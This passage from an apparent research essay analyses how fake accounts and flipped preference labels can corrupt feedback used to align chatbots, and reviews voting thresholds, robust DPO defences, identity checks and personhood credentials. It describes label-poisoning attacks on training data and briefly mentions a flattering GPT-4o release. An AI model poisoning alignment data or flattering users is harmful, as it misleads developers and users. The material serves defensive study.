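There is less evidence that people were doing this on a large scale in early 2026. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* (2026) describes an April study of about 4,800 survey responses from 12 companies. Fewer than 1 percent contained text that a human probably did not write. About 16 percent of 400 responses from another company, Amazon Mechanical Turk, contained such text, but those responses were so poor that the researchers suspected old-fashioned scripted bots.

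The survey company Prolific funded the study and supplied the detection tool. In a test, the tool correctly classified all 125 surveys completed by AI and all 124 completed by people, but Westwood objected that outside researchers could not check it. The study also recruited participants with high approval ratings, so it provides little evidence about newly opened accounts. The study's lead author, who works for Prolific, told Retraction Watch that he would not feel confident predicting even a couple of months ahead. A low rate in April is therefore weak evidence about the rate in December, and it doesn't establish that running such agents was expensive.

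*Reply to Westwood* (Rothschild, Barari and colleagues, 2026) makes a stronger argument for why costs may stay high. It argues that completing one survey is much easier than keeping many believable accounts on a platform that tracks identities, devices and behaviour over time. One of its five authors works for Prolific and another used to advise it, but the distinction is sound. In Huang and colleagues' formula, AI agents push the price per action towards zero but lower the price per account less.

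The protection this gives depends on what an account requires. An agent can't produce a genuine identity document, but it can build up months of ordinary activity. *How online studies must increase their defences against AI* observes that most research platforms require little proof that a participant is human. A chatbot that accepts thumbs-up ratings from anyone with an email address also requires little proof, so the main burden of an extra account is the effort of using it.

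Paying raters makes the problem worse, because an extra account can then earn more than it costs, which makes c negative in Wagman and Conitzer's model. Sybil-proofness would require every additional vote for A to reduce A's chances by enough to cancel the profit, while participation requires that no vote for A reduce them. No pooling rule can meet both requirements, so the developer would first have to make extra accounts unprofitable, for instance by checking identities.

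## Rules for when the share of fake accounts is limited

A developer who can't make every extra account unprofitable may still be able to keep most of them out. Shahaf, Shapiro and Talmon (2019), in *Sybil-Resilient Reality-Aware Social Choice*, accept that some Sybils will get in, assume a ceiling on their share of all accounts, and protect a default against them. They build on *Reality-Aware Social Choice* (2017), which treats the present state of affairs as an alternative in every vote. Their rules have to meet two conditions:

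- Safety: Sybils cannot force a change that most genuine accounts don't support.
- Liveness: genuine accounts can still make a change that every Sybil opposes.

A rule that never changes anything is perfectly safe, so safety is worth little without liveness.

### Half plus half the Sybil share

Suppose 100 accounts vote on whether to replace the default, answer A, with answer B. The developer knows that 20 of the accounts are Sybils but not which ones. The worst case for safety is that all 20 vote for B. A majority of the 80 genuine accounts is at least 41, so the developer should require at least 61 votes for B. With a lower threshold, B could win with the votes of 20 Sybils and only 40 genuine accounts, which is half of the genuine accounts rather than a majority.

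If σ is the Sybil share, the same reasoning gives the general threshold:

σ + (1 − σ)/2 = 1/2 + σ/2

In the worst case for liveness, all 20 Sybils vote for A, so the 61 votes B needs must all come from the 80 genuine accounts. The table shows how quickly this requirement grows.

| Sybil share | Votes B needs, out of all accounts | Support B needs among genuine accounts if all Sybils oppose it |
|---|---|---|
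| 0% | more than 50% | more than 50% |
| 5% | more than 52.5% | more than 55.3% |
| 10% | more than 55% | more than 61.1% |
| 20% | more than 60% | more than 75% |
| 30% | more than 65% | more than 92.9% |
| one third | more than 66.7% | more than 100% |

When Sybils make up one third of the accounts, even unanimous genuine accounts cannot overrule them, so liveness fails. *Sybil-Resilient Social Choice with Partial Participation* (Meir, Shapiro and colleagues, 2020) proves that no rule can preserve both safety and liveness at this share. With 99 accounts, 33 of them Sybils, liveness requires B to win in some case where all the Sybils oppose it, so B must be able to win with 66 votes or fewer. But 33 of those votes could equally have come from Sybils. At most 33 of the 66 genuine accounts would then support B, and safety would require A to stand. The developer sees the same votes in both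 cases, so any rule must give both the same result.

Limiting the share of fake accounts doesn't make a supermajority rule Sybil-proof. Suppose 45 of 80 people prefer B to the default, A, and the developer requires more than 60 percent to adopt B. B has 56 percent and loses. If one supporter opens eight more accounts, B gets 53 of 88 votes, just over 60 percent, and wins. Opponents can also gain from fake accounts. If 50 of the 80 people prefer B, it wins with 62.5 percent, but four extra accounts voting for A reduce that to 59.5 percent, and B loses. Neither result violates safety, because most people wanted B in the first case and the default stayed in place in the second.

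Shahaf and colleagues can use a threshold of 60 percent because they cap the number of Sybils and only try to stop Sybils from forcing an unpopular change. They say earlier impossibility results don't apply to their model because it includes a default, but this overstates the default's role, since with free accounts it allows little more than a veto.

### Several answers, or a point on a scale

With three or more answers, the simplest extension keeps the same threshold, so an answer replaces the default only if it gets more than 1/2 + σ/2 of all votes. If raters submit rankings, Shahaf and colleagues require the winner to beat every other answer head to head by that margin. Either way, the default can win even if nobody ranks it first.

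On a scale, such as how long a chatbot's answers should be, the rule starts from the median report. If that median is above the default, the rule deletes the highest reports, up to the Sybil share, and takes the median again. If the new median is still above the default, it becomes the outcome, and otherwise the default stands. The rule treats a median below the default the same way, but deletes the lowest reports.

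Suppose the default length is 5, seven genuine users report 4, 5, 6, 7, 8, 8 and 9, and three Sybils report 10. The median of the genuine reports is 7, but the median of all ten is 8. If the developer deletes the top three reports, the median returns to 7. This rule never moves the outcome further from the default than most genuine users want.

Meir and colleagues show that deleting these reports is equivalent to adding the same number of votes for the default. The target rule for free accounts also adds votes for the default, but it needs n − 1 of them for n accounts, so ten accounts require nine. With a ceiling on Sybils, three are enough for ten accounts, so the genuine accounts keep much more influence.

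### When genuine raters stay away

So far, we have assumed that everyone votes. In practice, someone who opens accounts to influence a vote will vote with all of them, while many genuine raters won't vote. *Tyranny of the Minority in Social Choice* (Meir, 2025) gives typical turnouts of 30 to 80 percent for Swiss referendums and 1 to 14 percent for participatory budgeting, in which residents vote on how to spend public money.

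Meir and colleagues deal with low turnout by adding virtual votes for the default and then applying ordinary majority rule, with ties going to the default. In the example with 100 votes, adding 20 virtual votes for A has the same effect as the 60 percent threshold, because B then needs more than 60 of the 120 votes.

Low turnout requires more virtual votes. Suppose there are 90 genuine raters and 10 Sybils, and 20 of the genuine raters don't vote. The developer receives 80 votes and wants to ensure that any change has the support of most of the 90 genuine raters, even if all 20 absentees oppose it. This requires 30 virtual votes. To win, the change B then needs at least 56 of the 80 real votes. At least 46 of those 56 are genuine, which is a majority of the 90. If all the Sybils oppose B, it needs the votes of 56 of the 70 genuine raters who voted, or 80 percent.

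If μ is the share of the whole population that stays away, and σ is again the Sybil share, a rule can be both safe and live only if

3σ + 2μ < 1.

So even without Sybils, more than half of the genuine raters have to vote. That rules out most public feedback on chatbots, where only a tiny fraction of users react to an answer.

The condition is strict because it has to hold even if all the absentees disagree with the voters. If the people who vote are a random sample of the genuine raters, the condition relaxes to 3σ + μ < 1, which means that genuine votes must outnumber Sybil votes by more than two to one. The developer then needs only one virtual vote per Sybil, which in the example means 10 virtual votes instead of 30.

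People who leave ratings are unlikely to be a random sample, though. Meir notes that some age, racial and income groups vote in much higher numbers than others in participatory budgeting. He suggests, among other things, inviting a small random sample of voters, who have more reason to take part because each has more influence. A developer who did this could raise turnout among genuine raters, but a random sample of accounts would include Sybils too.

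### Who chooses the default

None of these rules is neutral, because they all favor the default. With a 20 percent ceiling on fake accounts, the default stays in place if it gets at least 40 of 100 votes. If 55 accounts want a chatbot to joke about politicians and 45 don't, the chatbot will joke about them only if that is the default. Whoever chooses the default therefore decides every question on which each side has between 40 and 60 percent support.

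Sybils can also preserve the default much more easily than they can change it. If 20 Sybils support the default, it survives even when 60 of the 80 genuine accounts oppose it. Safety only protects against unwanted changes, so it doesn't help those 60 accounts.

How much this matters in AI training depends on what the default is. The current model is an obvious choice because its behaviour is known and people already use it, but the rule would then protect any mistake that has already reached users. If OpenAI had treated the flattering version of GPT-4o as the default, a simple majority would not have been enough to withdraw it. For a new ability, such as making purchases for users, there may be no current behaviour to use as the default.

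Published rules, such as OpenAI's Model Spec, last longer than any one model and give people something definite to vote on. They suit public consultations, where people can propose amendments. However, the company writes the rules, so its position has the advantage of being the default on every question they cover, and the rules may omit other questions or address them only vaguely.

Refusing to answer is a sensible default for requests that could lead to serious harm. It is harder to justify for questions such as those about contraception, where refusing isn't neutral because some people consider an answer essential and others consider it wrong. In a pool of 100 accounts with a 20 percent limit on fakes, 20 Sybils and 20 of the 80 genuine accounts could together prevent the chatbot from answering.

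Raters could vote on the default first, but that vote would need its own default. Shahaf and colleagues had a similar problem with choosing a value on a scale. They found no safe way to choose one from scratch, so they considered only how to update an existing value.

### Reward learning with a limited number of false labels

Machine-learning researchers make a similar assumption when they put a ceiling on the share of comparisons that an attacker can corrupt. Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025), in *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, let the attacker inspect all n comparisons and then choose the labels of a share α of them, where α is less than one half. For rewards that are weighted sums of d features, they prove that the trained policy falls short of the best one by at most a constant times

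√α + √(d/n).

More data shrinks the second term but not the first, so some of the possible damage always remains. If the comparisons vary enough in every feature, the first term improves from √α to α. The constant can be very large because it grows exponentially with the size of the rewards. If rewards range from −5 to 5, the constant includes a factor of about 150, and the guarantee may be too weak to be useful even when α is 1 percent.

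*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies a method that trains the policy without a reward model. Yang, Xu and Lai assume an attacker reverses at most K labels. In their simplified model, reversing a label has a larger effect on training when the two answers have very different features. The developer can calculate this effect without knowing which labels are false, so their defense removes the K comparisons with the largest potential effects and trains on the rest.

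Whichever labels the attacker reverses, up to a limit of K, the resulting policy provably stays within a fixed distance of the one that standard training would have produced from clean data. That distance accounts for both the false labels that remain and the honest ones the developer has thrown away. The proof also assumes that training never moves the model's weights too far from their starting point.

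In the experiments, the effect of removing comparisons depended on the attack. When the attacker reversed the 30 percent of labels with the largest potential effects, removal reduced the policy's distance from the clean policy, measured by KL divergence, from 0.155 to 0.018. Against an attack designed to steer the model towards a chosen policy, removal alone made the results worse in tests on three smaller datasets with 20 or 30 percent of labels reversed.

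A penalty for moving away from the existing model helped most against that attack. On one dataset, with 30 percent of labels reversed, the penalty alone cut the distance from 0.110 to 0.043, and removing comparisons as well brought it to 0.039. With only 5 percent reversed, however, the penalty doubled the distance from 0.015 to 0.030. Much like virtual votes for a default, the penalty limits both what an attacker can change and the changes that honest raters want.

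These guarantees limit the damage from cheating but don't remove the reason to cheat. An attacker can still gain anything within the limit, and if enough raters cheat for that gain, the share of false labels exceeds the ceiling and the guarantee no longer applies. A Sybil-proof rule, by contrast, works even if every rater is looking for an advantage.

Reversing labels also differs from adding accounts, because a chatbot user with Sybils can add new comparisons to the data and may report a sincere preference every time. A limit on the share of reversed labels in the whole dataset does not protect each question, since 1 percent of a million comparisons is enough to reverse every label on a question that has only 500.

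Developers who keep training a model on new feedback face attackers who can watch the model and adapt. In *Keeping up with dynamic attackers*, Bose, Lessard and colleagues (2025) calculate limits on the damage when each new piece of data has a fixed chance of coming from such an attacker. So far these limits cover only estimating an average and simple two-way classification, which are both much easier than training a chatbot.

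### Estimating the Sybil share

These rules depend on the share of fake accounts, which the developer doesn't know. Shahaf and colleagues suggest drawing accounts at random, checking whether each is genuine, for example by looking at its Facebook profile, and adding a safety margin to the estimated share. If 20 of 400 sampled accounts are fake, the estimate is 5 percent, and the developer can be about 95 percent confident that the true share is below roughly 7 percent.

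That calculation assumes the checks are accurate, which is harder to ensure. Suppose reviewers find that 15 percent of accounts are fake, and the developer therefore requires more than 57.5 percent of votes for a change. If the reviewers caught only half the fakes, the true share is 30 percent. Out of 100 accounts, 30 Sybils and 28 of the 70 genuine accounts could then pass a change, with the support of just 40 percent of the genuine accounts.

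Sampling is especially poor at finding people who hold several plausible accounts. Each of Ana's accounts may look genuine on its own, and only a comparison would show that they belong to the same person. In a random sample of 1 percent of accounts, the chance that a given pair of hers both appear is about one in 10,000, so to find the match reviewers would have to compare each sampled account with the whole pool.

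Large platforms publish estimates of their share of fake accounts. Meta put fake accounts at about 4 percent of Facebook's daily active people worldwide in the third quarter of 2025 and 5 percent in the fourth, when it took action against 1.1 billion fake accounts. Meta has far more data about its users than most AI developers have about their raters, but its estimates of how many unique people use its services are still uncertain. In its *Earnings Presentation Q2 2026* (2026), Meta says that its methods for matching accounts to people require significant judgement and rely on limited samples.

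Even an accurate figure for the share of Sybils on a whole platform could mislead a developer about a particular vote. Suppose 50 of 1,000 accounts are Sybils and all of them vote, but only 10 percent of the 950 genuine accounts do. The Sybils then cast 50 of 145 votes, or 34 percent, which exceeds the one-third limit.

Developers of reward models have the same problem in choosing K. If K is too low, the guarantee fails, and if it is too high, they discard honest data. In a test where the attacker had reversed 20 percent of labels, Yang and colleagues chose the assumed share that brought the policy closest to one trained on clean data, a comparison a real developer could not make. Only 15 of the 36 chosen shares were 20 percent or higher, so the guarantee did not cover the other 21.

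People who like the default can also manipulate the estimate. If they open many obviously fake accounts, a developer who checks a random sample of all accounts will find a higher Sybil share and require a larger supermajority. Raising the estimate from 10 to 30 percent raises the threshold from 55 to 65 percent, even if none of the new accounts votes. The developer can avoid this by sampling only accounts that voted, but still has to work out which accounts belong to the same person.

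## Checking that raters are distinct people

A developer who knows that every account belongs to a different person can use ordinary majority rule, without a default or a coin toss. To check this, either raters have to give up some of their pseudonymity or the developer has to stop letting everyone take part. Checking identities removes the Sybil problem, but not the faults that pooling rules have even when each person holds one account. For example, raters can still gain by lying under a Borda count.

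### Checking only the accounts that could matter

Conitzer and Yokoo thought that requiring something like a social security number from everyone would cause most online services to fail, because users hate giving it out. *Limited Verification of Identities to Induce False-Name-Proofness* (Conitzer, 2007) proposed a compromise in which the developer collects the votes first, then asks for identification only where extra accounts could have changed the result. A person with several accounts can respond for only one of them, because using the same document twice would reveal that the accounts share an owner. The developer deletes the vote of any account that doesn't respond and repeats the process with the remaining votes.

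In a majority vote between two answers, the developer checks one more account than the losing answer has votes. If A has 600 votes and B has 400, the developer checks 401 of A's accounts and none of B's. In the earlier example, Ana voted for A from three accounts, and Ben and Chloe voted for B. The developer asks all three of Ana's accounts for identification. She can respond for only one, so the count becomes 1–2. B now leads, so the developer checks Ben and Chloe, and B wins.

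Checking 401 of A's 600 accounts is enough. If one person held 200 of them but had used only one, A would still have won by 401 to 400, so the extra accounts brought no advantage. Only someone with at least 201 accounts could have changed the result. Any 201 of A's accounts include at least two that the developer checks, because it leaves only 199 unchecked. Conitzer's general condition is that the developer must check at least two accounts in any set that would have benefited a single owner.

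The method saves most when the vote is lopsided. A 900–100 vote needs 101 checks, while a 501–499 vote needs 500.

Honest raters who refuse to identify themselves lose their votes too. When the procedure ends, the winning answer has more identified supporters than the other answer has accounts left, so the answer with more supporters willing to show identification always wins. Suppose 600 people want a chatbot to talk frankly about illegal drugs and 400 don't. If 300 of the 600 would attach their names to their opinion, but 360 of the 400 would, the minority wins.

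Limited verification also works better for a vote than for a reward model. In standard reward-model training, each additional comparison moves the fitted reward a little, so even a second account can benefit its owner. Under Conitzer's condition, the developer would then have to check both accounts in every pair that might share an owner, which means checking nearly everyone. The method fails if Ana can buy accounts backed by other people's genuine documents.

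### Using links between accounts

In 2009, Facebook let its users vote on new terms of use. It couldn't be sure who was behind each account, but it knew which accounts were linked as friends. *False-Name-Proofness in Social Networks* (Conitzer, Immorlica and colleagues, 2010) showed how to use these links against Sybils.

Suppose Ana opens ten fake accounts. She can link them to each other and to her real account, but other people reject friend requests from accounts they don't recognise, so every chain of friendships from a fake account to the rest of the network runs through Ana's real account. The developer starts with some accounts it knows belong to real people, and excludes any account that it could disconnect from them by removing one other account. It needs these trusted accounts because Ana could build a fake network as large and intricate as the real one, and the developer couldn't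 tell from the links alone which was real.

Two conspirators can defeat this by both befriending the same fake accounts. The developer therefore sets k to the size of the largest group it expects to conspire, and excludes every account that could be cut off by removing k or fewer others. It repeats the test on the remaining accounts until no more drop out, because excluded fake accounts might otherwise still supply the links that save other accounts from exclusion.

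The method wrongly excludes real people with few connections. If k is 2, anyone with only two friends on the platform, neither of them trusted, loses their vote. It can also exclude whole communities. For example, 200 speakers of a minority language might all know each other but be linked to everyone else only through two bilingual members. Unless some of the 200 are already trusted, the other 198 look just like a large set of Sybils. Conitzer and Yokoo considered it reasonable to lose a few genuine accounts if this rarely happens. The loss is more serious when the excluded people share a language or a way of life, because the pool then loses opinions it probably had too few of already. The developer can reduce the damage by verifying the identities of enough people in such communities and treating them as trusted.

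Most AI developers can't use this method, because annotators and chatbot users don't usually have friends lists. Meta is an exception, but even there the method depends on people refusing friend requests from strangers. People may find it harder to refuse an AI agent that has chatted pleasantly with them for months than a blank profile.

### Proving that you are one person

A personhood credential is a digital proof that its holder is a real person who has enrolled only once. It can work without telling the developer who the holder is. A typical design has four steps:

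1. An issuer checks that the applicant is a person who hasn't enrolled before, for example by scanning an iris or inspecting a passport.
2. The applicant's phone creates a secret number, and the issuer adds a scrambled version of it to a public list.
3. When the person opens an account with a developer, the phone proves that it knows the secret behind one of the entries on the list, without revealing which. Cryptographers call this a zero-knowledge proof.
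4. The phone also sends a code that it calculates from the secret and the developer's name, and proves that it calculated the code correctly.

If Ana tries to open a second account with the same developer, her phone produces the same code and the developer rejects the account. Another company receives a different code, so the two companies can't use the codes to match her accounts. The phone could also calculate a new code for each question. The developer could then enforce one vote per question without learning which votes on different questions came from the same person.

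The developer still has to trust the issuer, which acts as Douceur's certifying authority. An issuer that enrols some people twice, or invents people, creates Sybils with valid credentials.

A weakness of biometric checks is that people can't replace an iris after a leak. World, a project that Sam Altman of OpenAI co-founded, scans irises with a device called the Orb. Ohlhaver, Nikulin and Berman explain in *Compressed to 0* that World tries to limit this risk by storing a code derived from the iris instead of the scan. They also quote World's white paper, in which the company says it expects determined attackers to fool or compromise the Orb at times.

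Some researchers have tried to design a test that each person can pass only once, which would remove the need for an issuer's records. Early versions relied on memory and were designed so that anyone retaking the test would confuse it with the first attempt. According to Conitzer and Yokoo, results with human subjects fell far short of what practical use would require.

### Real people under someone else's control

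Ohlhaver and colleagues studied Idena, a blockchain network that launched in August 2019 and tried to give each person one account, one vote and one share of the rewards. Every one to three weeks, all participants took a test at the same moment. They had two minutes to solve six puzzles, each a set of pictures that formed a sensible story in one order but not in another. Douceur had shown that tests work only if everyone takes them at once. Idena's tests kept bots out until at least May 2022, when the study ends. The researchers estimate, from anecdotal evidence, that even unusually quick people could pass the test for only two or three accounts.

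Idena also made accounts risky to buy by locking 20 percent of each account's earnings as a deposit. Anyone with the account's secret key could withdraw the deposit, which closed the account, so a seller who kept a copy of the key could do this after being paid.

Operators got around this by paying people in local currency to take the test, then keeping the keys to the accounts and collecting the rewards. The first clue was that many accounts sent their rewards to the same address at the same time. One operator told Idena's team that he had found more than 500 willing people, and another, in Indonesia, ran over 1,400 paid accounts. The median reward was $14 per round for roughly 15 minutes of work. The researchers put the median hourly wage at $0.72 in Indonesia and $2.18 in Russia, so an operator could pay participants that wage and keep most of the reward.

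Twenty-three operators controlled at least roughly 40 percent of all accounts by May 2022 and received about 48 percent of the rewards. They made up less than 0.6 percent of the separate parties in the network. The three largest controlled about 19 percent of the accounts.

Nikulin is a founder of Idena, and he and Berman both hold its tokens, but the findings are unflattering to the project. The main uncertainty is how many participants were exploited, because a group that knowingly shares an operator leaves the same trail of payments as people who have never seen their own keys. A developer needs to know who decides how the accounts vote. If the 23 operators had controlled the votes of 40 percent of the accounts in a consultation about chatbots, they would have exceeded the one-third limit at which no rule can both prevent unwanted changes and allow wanted ones.

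A credential shows that a person exists, not that the opinion sent with it is theirs. The holder may have rented it out, followed an employer's orders or left the rating to an AI agent. Requiring a new iris scan with every vote would prove that the holder was present, but Idena's hired participants were present too. Credentials therefore make extra accounts cost money but don't rule them out, and the price could be low if the holders are poor and don't care how the chatbot behaves.

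Idena's operators wanted rewards. Ordinary thumbs-up ratings pay nothing, so fewer people would build a business on them, but a developer who paid every verified rater would restore the incentive.

Proof of personhood spread in 2026, though not smoothly. In June, the company behind World cut staff (TechSpot, 2026, *Sam Altman's other startup is laying off workers*). In July, the World Foundation raised $52 million by selling its tokens. *World Foundation raises $52 million in token sale to scale proof-of-human infrastructure* (Dina, 2026) linked the sale to plans to expand World's credential on Zoom, Tinder and Docusign. In September, World released free software for zero-knowledge proofs, intended for uses such as age checks (McConvey, 2026, *World releases open-source toolkit for privacy-preserving identity proofs*).

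*World brings biometric proof of human to banking and AI agents* (Singal, 2026) describes tools for banks that World launched in October, including a way to verify AI agents. Verifying that an agent acts for a real person could help a bank decide whom to hold responsible for a payment. It would help a developer less, because they want to know whose judgement a rating expresses.

### How public consultations admit people

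Collective alignment projects have mostly avoided these technologies. Instead, they limit participation to people they invite, usually through a company that already has a list of potential participants.

For Collective Constitutional AI, Anthropic and the non-profit Collective Intelligence Project asked Americans to help write rules for a chatbot. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that 1,002 adults took part. The survey company PureSpectrum recruited them to match the US population by age, gender, income and region. The organisers couldn't balance the sample by race because they relied on the company's demographic data.

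Participants voted on each other's statements on Polis, an online discussion platform, and had to cast at least 30 votes before adding a statement of their own. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes. Moderators removed or merged most of the statements, leaving 275. Software then sorted the participants into two groups by how they had voted, and the researchers scored each statement s by its group-aware consensus:

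GAC(s) = P(agree | group 1, s) × P(agree | group 2, s)

Each factor is the estimated probability that a random member of that group agrees with the statement. The researchers selected statements from the highest score down until they had as many distinct ideas as Anthropic's own constitution, which put the cut-off at 0.723. A statement that 90 percent of one group and 80 percent of the other supported would score 0.72 and narrowly miss the cut-off. The researchers rewrote the selected statements as principles and trained a research model on them.

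Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI* mentions removing "invalid participants" but describes no identity check. Anthropic also merged statements that repeated the same idea, which stopped repetition from adding weight. It acknowledged that keeping the duplicates would in some sense have preserved majority opinion better, and wasn't sure it had chosen correctly. Voting rules that ignore repeated ballots have the same drawback.

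OpenAI names no recruiter and describes no identity check for the roughly 1,000 people in its 2025 consultation on the Model Spec. About a third lived in the US, and all had to be able to read English, though they could explain their choices in their native language. Participants ranked answers, an AI model ranked the same answers according to the Model Spec, and the two agreed about 80 percent of the time. Researchers and AI models drafted changes from the disagreements rather than counting the rankings as votes. In its internal review, OpenAI would probably catch a crude attempt to push through a strange rule, but the review doesn't guarantee real participants any influence. OpenAI didn't ask participants afterward whether the final proposals reflected what they had meant.

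A successor, *CoVal* (Hitzig, Gordon and colleagues, January 2026), published lists of criteria, such as "Give a factual reply only," that the same participants had rated or written for particular prompts. After cleaning, the data covered 986 prompts and about 15,000 criteria. In a follow-up study with 982 people, 297 of them new, participants preferred the answer that scored higher on these criteria slightly more than 60 percent of the time.

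In the fuller version of the data, a criterion's weight is its average rating, from −10 to 10, multiplied by the fourth root of the number of people who rated it. When a participant writes a criterion, only that participant rates it. A criterion that its writer rates 10 therefore has the same weight as one that 16 people rate 5 on average, because the fourth root of 16 is 2. If Ana used three accounts to express the same wish in different words, and rated each version 10, the three criteria would have a total weight of 30. If three people each gave 10 to a single shared criterion, its weight would be only about 13.

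The shorter version of the data reduces this problem by merging criteria that repeat the same idea. But it keeps at most four criteria per prompt, and Hitzig and colleagues warn that it often reflects the group's dominant views. Ana would also have had trouble reaching the right prompt. About 17 of the roughly 1,000 participants saw each one, so if OpenAI assigned prompts at random, an extra account had less than a 2 percent chance of seeing any particular prompt.

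In March 2026, OpenAI said it was investing in public feedback mechanisms like collective alignment. Anthropic's larger effort is a survey of opinions about AI, not a vote on how its models should behave. The first Anthropic Public Record (Anthropic, 2026) reported answers from 51,993 people on an online panel run by the polling company YouGov. Quotas and weighting matched the sample to the US population aged 16 and over.

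### Invited panels and open polls

Conitzer and Yokoo describe the campaign to choose the "New Seven Wonders of the World", in which anyone could vote by phone or with an email address. People could also buy additional votes, though opening another email account was much cheaper. Some vote counts were unreasonably large, and UNESCO distanced itself from the campaign, but the result still gained some legitimacy with the public.

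An invited panel is harder to enter several times, but it introduces sampling error, because a small group differs from the population by chance. If opinion is evenly split, the 95 percent margin of error for a random sample of n people is about 0.98/√n. In an open poll, if Sybils cast a share σ of the votes and all vote the same way, they move an evenly split result by σ/2. A Sybil share of about 1.96/√n therefore moves the result by as much as the panel's margin of error.

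| People on the panel | Sampling error | Sybil share that moves a poll as far | Sybils needed against 100,000 genuine voters |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | ±9.8 points | 19.6% | 24,400 |
| 1,000 | ±3.1 points | 6.2% | 6,600 |
| 10,000 | ±1.0 point | 2.0% | 2,000 |

So a panel of 1,000 is about as accurate as an open poll of 100,000 people to which somebody has added 6,600 accounts. This comparison favours the open poll because it assumes that the genuine voters are typical of the population, when in practice the people who turn up often care unusually strongly. The owner of the Sybils also chooses which side benefits, whereas sampling error is equally likely to help either side.

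Real panels are somewhat less precise than the formula suggests. Anthropic gives its national survey a margin of 0.6 points, which a purely random sample could match with roughly 27,000 people, about half the number Anthropic surveyed. The difference probably comes largely from weighting, since the survey deliberately included many people from small states. In individual states the margin ranges from 2.6 to 9.1 points, so a panel large enough for a whole country can still give imprecise estimates for a small group within it.

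Panels don't exclude Sybils automatically either. Someone with several accounts on a survey company's list may receive several invitations, and the payment gives people a reason to open extra accounts. But if the company invites accounts at random and most of them respond, the Sybil share of the panel stays close to the Sybil share of the list. In an open poll, low turnout among genuine voters can make the Sybil share of votes far higher than the Sybil share of accounts. A panel is also small enough to check properly, since inspecting 1,000 people's documents or meeting them in person costs much less than doing the same for 100,000 voters.

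The more serious objection to panels is that the organiser decides who belongs on them. Collective Constitutional AI admitted only people who said they had recently discussed generative AI with friends or family and had read news about it. The organisers added this filter because participants in pilots without it were confused and wrote off-topic statements. They judged the effect on the sample acceptable because 58 percent of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023, but many of the other 42 percent will also be affected by AI.

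A filter like this can distort a result more than sampling error or a moderate number of Sybils. Suppose 60 percent of the people who know about AI support a rule, but only 40 percent of the others do. If the first group makes up 58 percent of the population, overall support is 51.6 percent, while a panel drawn only from that group shows 60 percent. In an open poll of the whole population, Sybils would have to make up about 17 percent of accounts to produce the same error. Inviting more people who pass the filter wouldn't reduce the panel's error.

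The organisers of Collective Constitutional AI published their screening questions, so outsiders can at least see whom they left out. They had also considered recruiting through social media advertisements, opinion articles or their own contacts, any of which would have produced a different group of participants. Austin (2026), in *AI Governance Is Being Decided Now*, argues that any structure for governing AI must be representative, transparent and accountable. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, calls for a citizens' assembly that is independent of both AI companies and national governments. With an independent organiser, the developer would no longer control who is invited, but both raters and developers would have to trust the organiser to admit each person only once.

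## Counting similar accounts as one

A developer who can't check identities can compare the feedback instead. Accounts that rate answers in the same way, or submit nearly the same data, may belong to one person. The developer can group such accounts and give each group a fixed weight, however many accounts it contains. The owner then gains nothing by adding another similar account. This method works much better for buying data than for counting opinions.

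### What each contributor's data is worth

Burnat and Davidson (2026), in *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution*, study a buyer who trains a model on data from several contributors and wants to pay each of them for the improvement their data brings. The Shapley value is a common way to measure that improvement. If the contributors' datasets are added one at a time, each contributor gets credit for how much the model improves when their data is added. A contributor's Shapley value is their average credit over all possible orders.

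Suppose Ana has a set of English sentences and Ben has the French translations. Each set is useless for training a translation model without the other, and together they are worth 1. Whoever adds their set second gets all the credit. Each is second in one of the two possible orders, so each gets 1/2 on average.

Ana now splits her sentences between two accounts, and the model works only if it has all three parts. Each of the three accounts comes last in two of the six possible orders, so each gets 1/3, and Ana collects 2/3 for the same data.

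The gain from splitting into several accounts is larger when more people are involved. If n contributors are all needed, one who splits into k accounts multiplies their payment by nk/(n + k − 1). With ten contributors and three accounts, the payment is 2.5 times as high.

Burnat and Davidson conclude that no payment rule can give every account its exact Shapley value and also be Sybil-proof, even if the data is always worth either 0 or 1. The example is enough to prove this, because the Shapley value requires paying Ana 1/2 before the split and 2/3 after it. It also shows that no rule can be Sybil-proof if it pays out the full value and pays accounts equally when they contribute equally, because any such rule must pay Ana the same amounts.

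A buyer can avoid this problem by dropping one of those two requirements. The Banzhaf value averages an account's contribution over all possible sets of the other accounts. After the split, each account's data helps only when both of the others are present, which happens in one set out of four. Ana's two accounts get 1/4 each, so she gains nothing by splitting, but the buyer pays out only 3/4 of the value. If the buyer scales up the payments to pay out the full value, Ana gets 2/3 again.

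Paying a fixed amount per example also removes any gain from splitting data across accounts. But data, unlike wealth, can be copied. In Burnat and Davidson's tests, a contributor who submitted copies under extra accounts raised their payment under this rule by 77 percent.

### Paying groups of copies

Burnat and Davidson's remedy is to calculate the Shapley value for groups of similar data instead of for accounts:

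1. Compare the submitted items and link any two that look like copies, using file fingerprints, similarity scores or records of where the data came from.
2. Put items in the same group if a chain of links connects them.
3. Replace each group with a standard version, such as a single copy of a repeated item.
4. Calculate the Shapley value of each group.
5. Divide each group's payment among the accounts that supplied its items.

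Extra accounts provably bring no gain under two conditions. They must leave the groups and their standard versions unchanged, and the last step must give the person the same total share as before. Dividing the payment equally between accounts can break the second condition. If Ana and a stranger each supply the same photo from one account, each gets half of the payment for it, but if Ana supplies it from three accounts, she gets three quarters.

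The researchers tested the method on an artificial classification task with eight contributors, each with 60 examples. The table shows what an attacker earned as a multiple of the honest payment, averaged over 50 runs.

| What the attacker does | Shapley value per account | Groups based on similarity | Groups based on true ownership |
|---|---|---|---|
| Submits copies under extra accounts | 1.74 | 0.96 | 0.96 |
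| Splits distinct data among three accounts | 1.60 | 1.61 | 1.00 |

Grouping removes the profit from copying data but not from splitting distinct data across accounts. If Ana puts her cat photos in one account and her dog photos in another, the photos in one account don't resemble those in the other, and the data looks the same as if two people had supplied it. The last column shows that the method would work if the buyer knew who owned the accounts. To learn that, the buyer needs evidence about the accounts themselves, such as shared payment details, which brings back the problem of checking identities.

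Similarity can also link the wrong people. In another test, Burnat and Davidson added errors to the groups. Without any grouping, copying earned the attacker 1.71 times the honest payment. When the software wrongly linked 20 percent of the unrelated pairs, the attacker earned 1.89 times the honest payment, and at 40 percent 2.46 times, so the defence was worse than none. This happened because each group's payment is divided equally, so when an honest contributor is grouped with several of the attacker's accounts, those accounts receive most of the money. Missing 40 percent of the true links did much less harm, raising the attacker's payment only to 1.13 times the honest payment.

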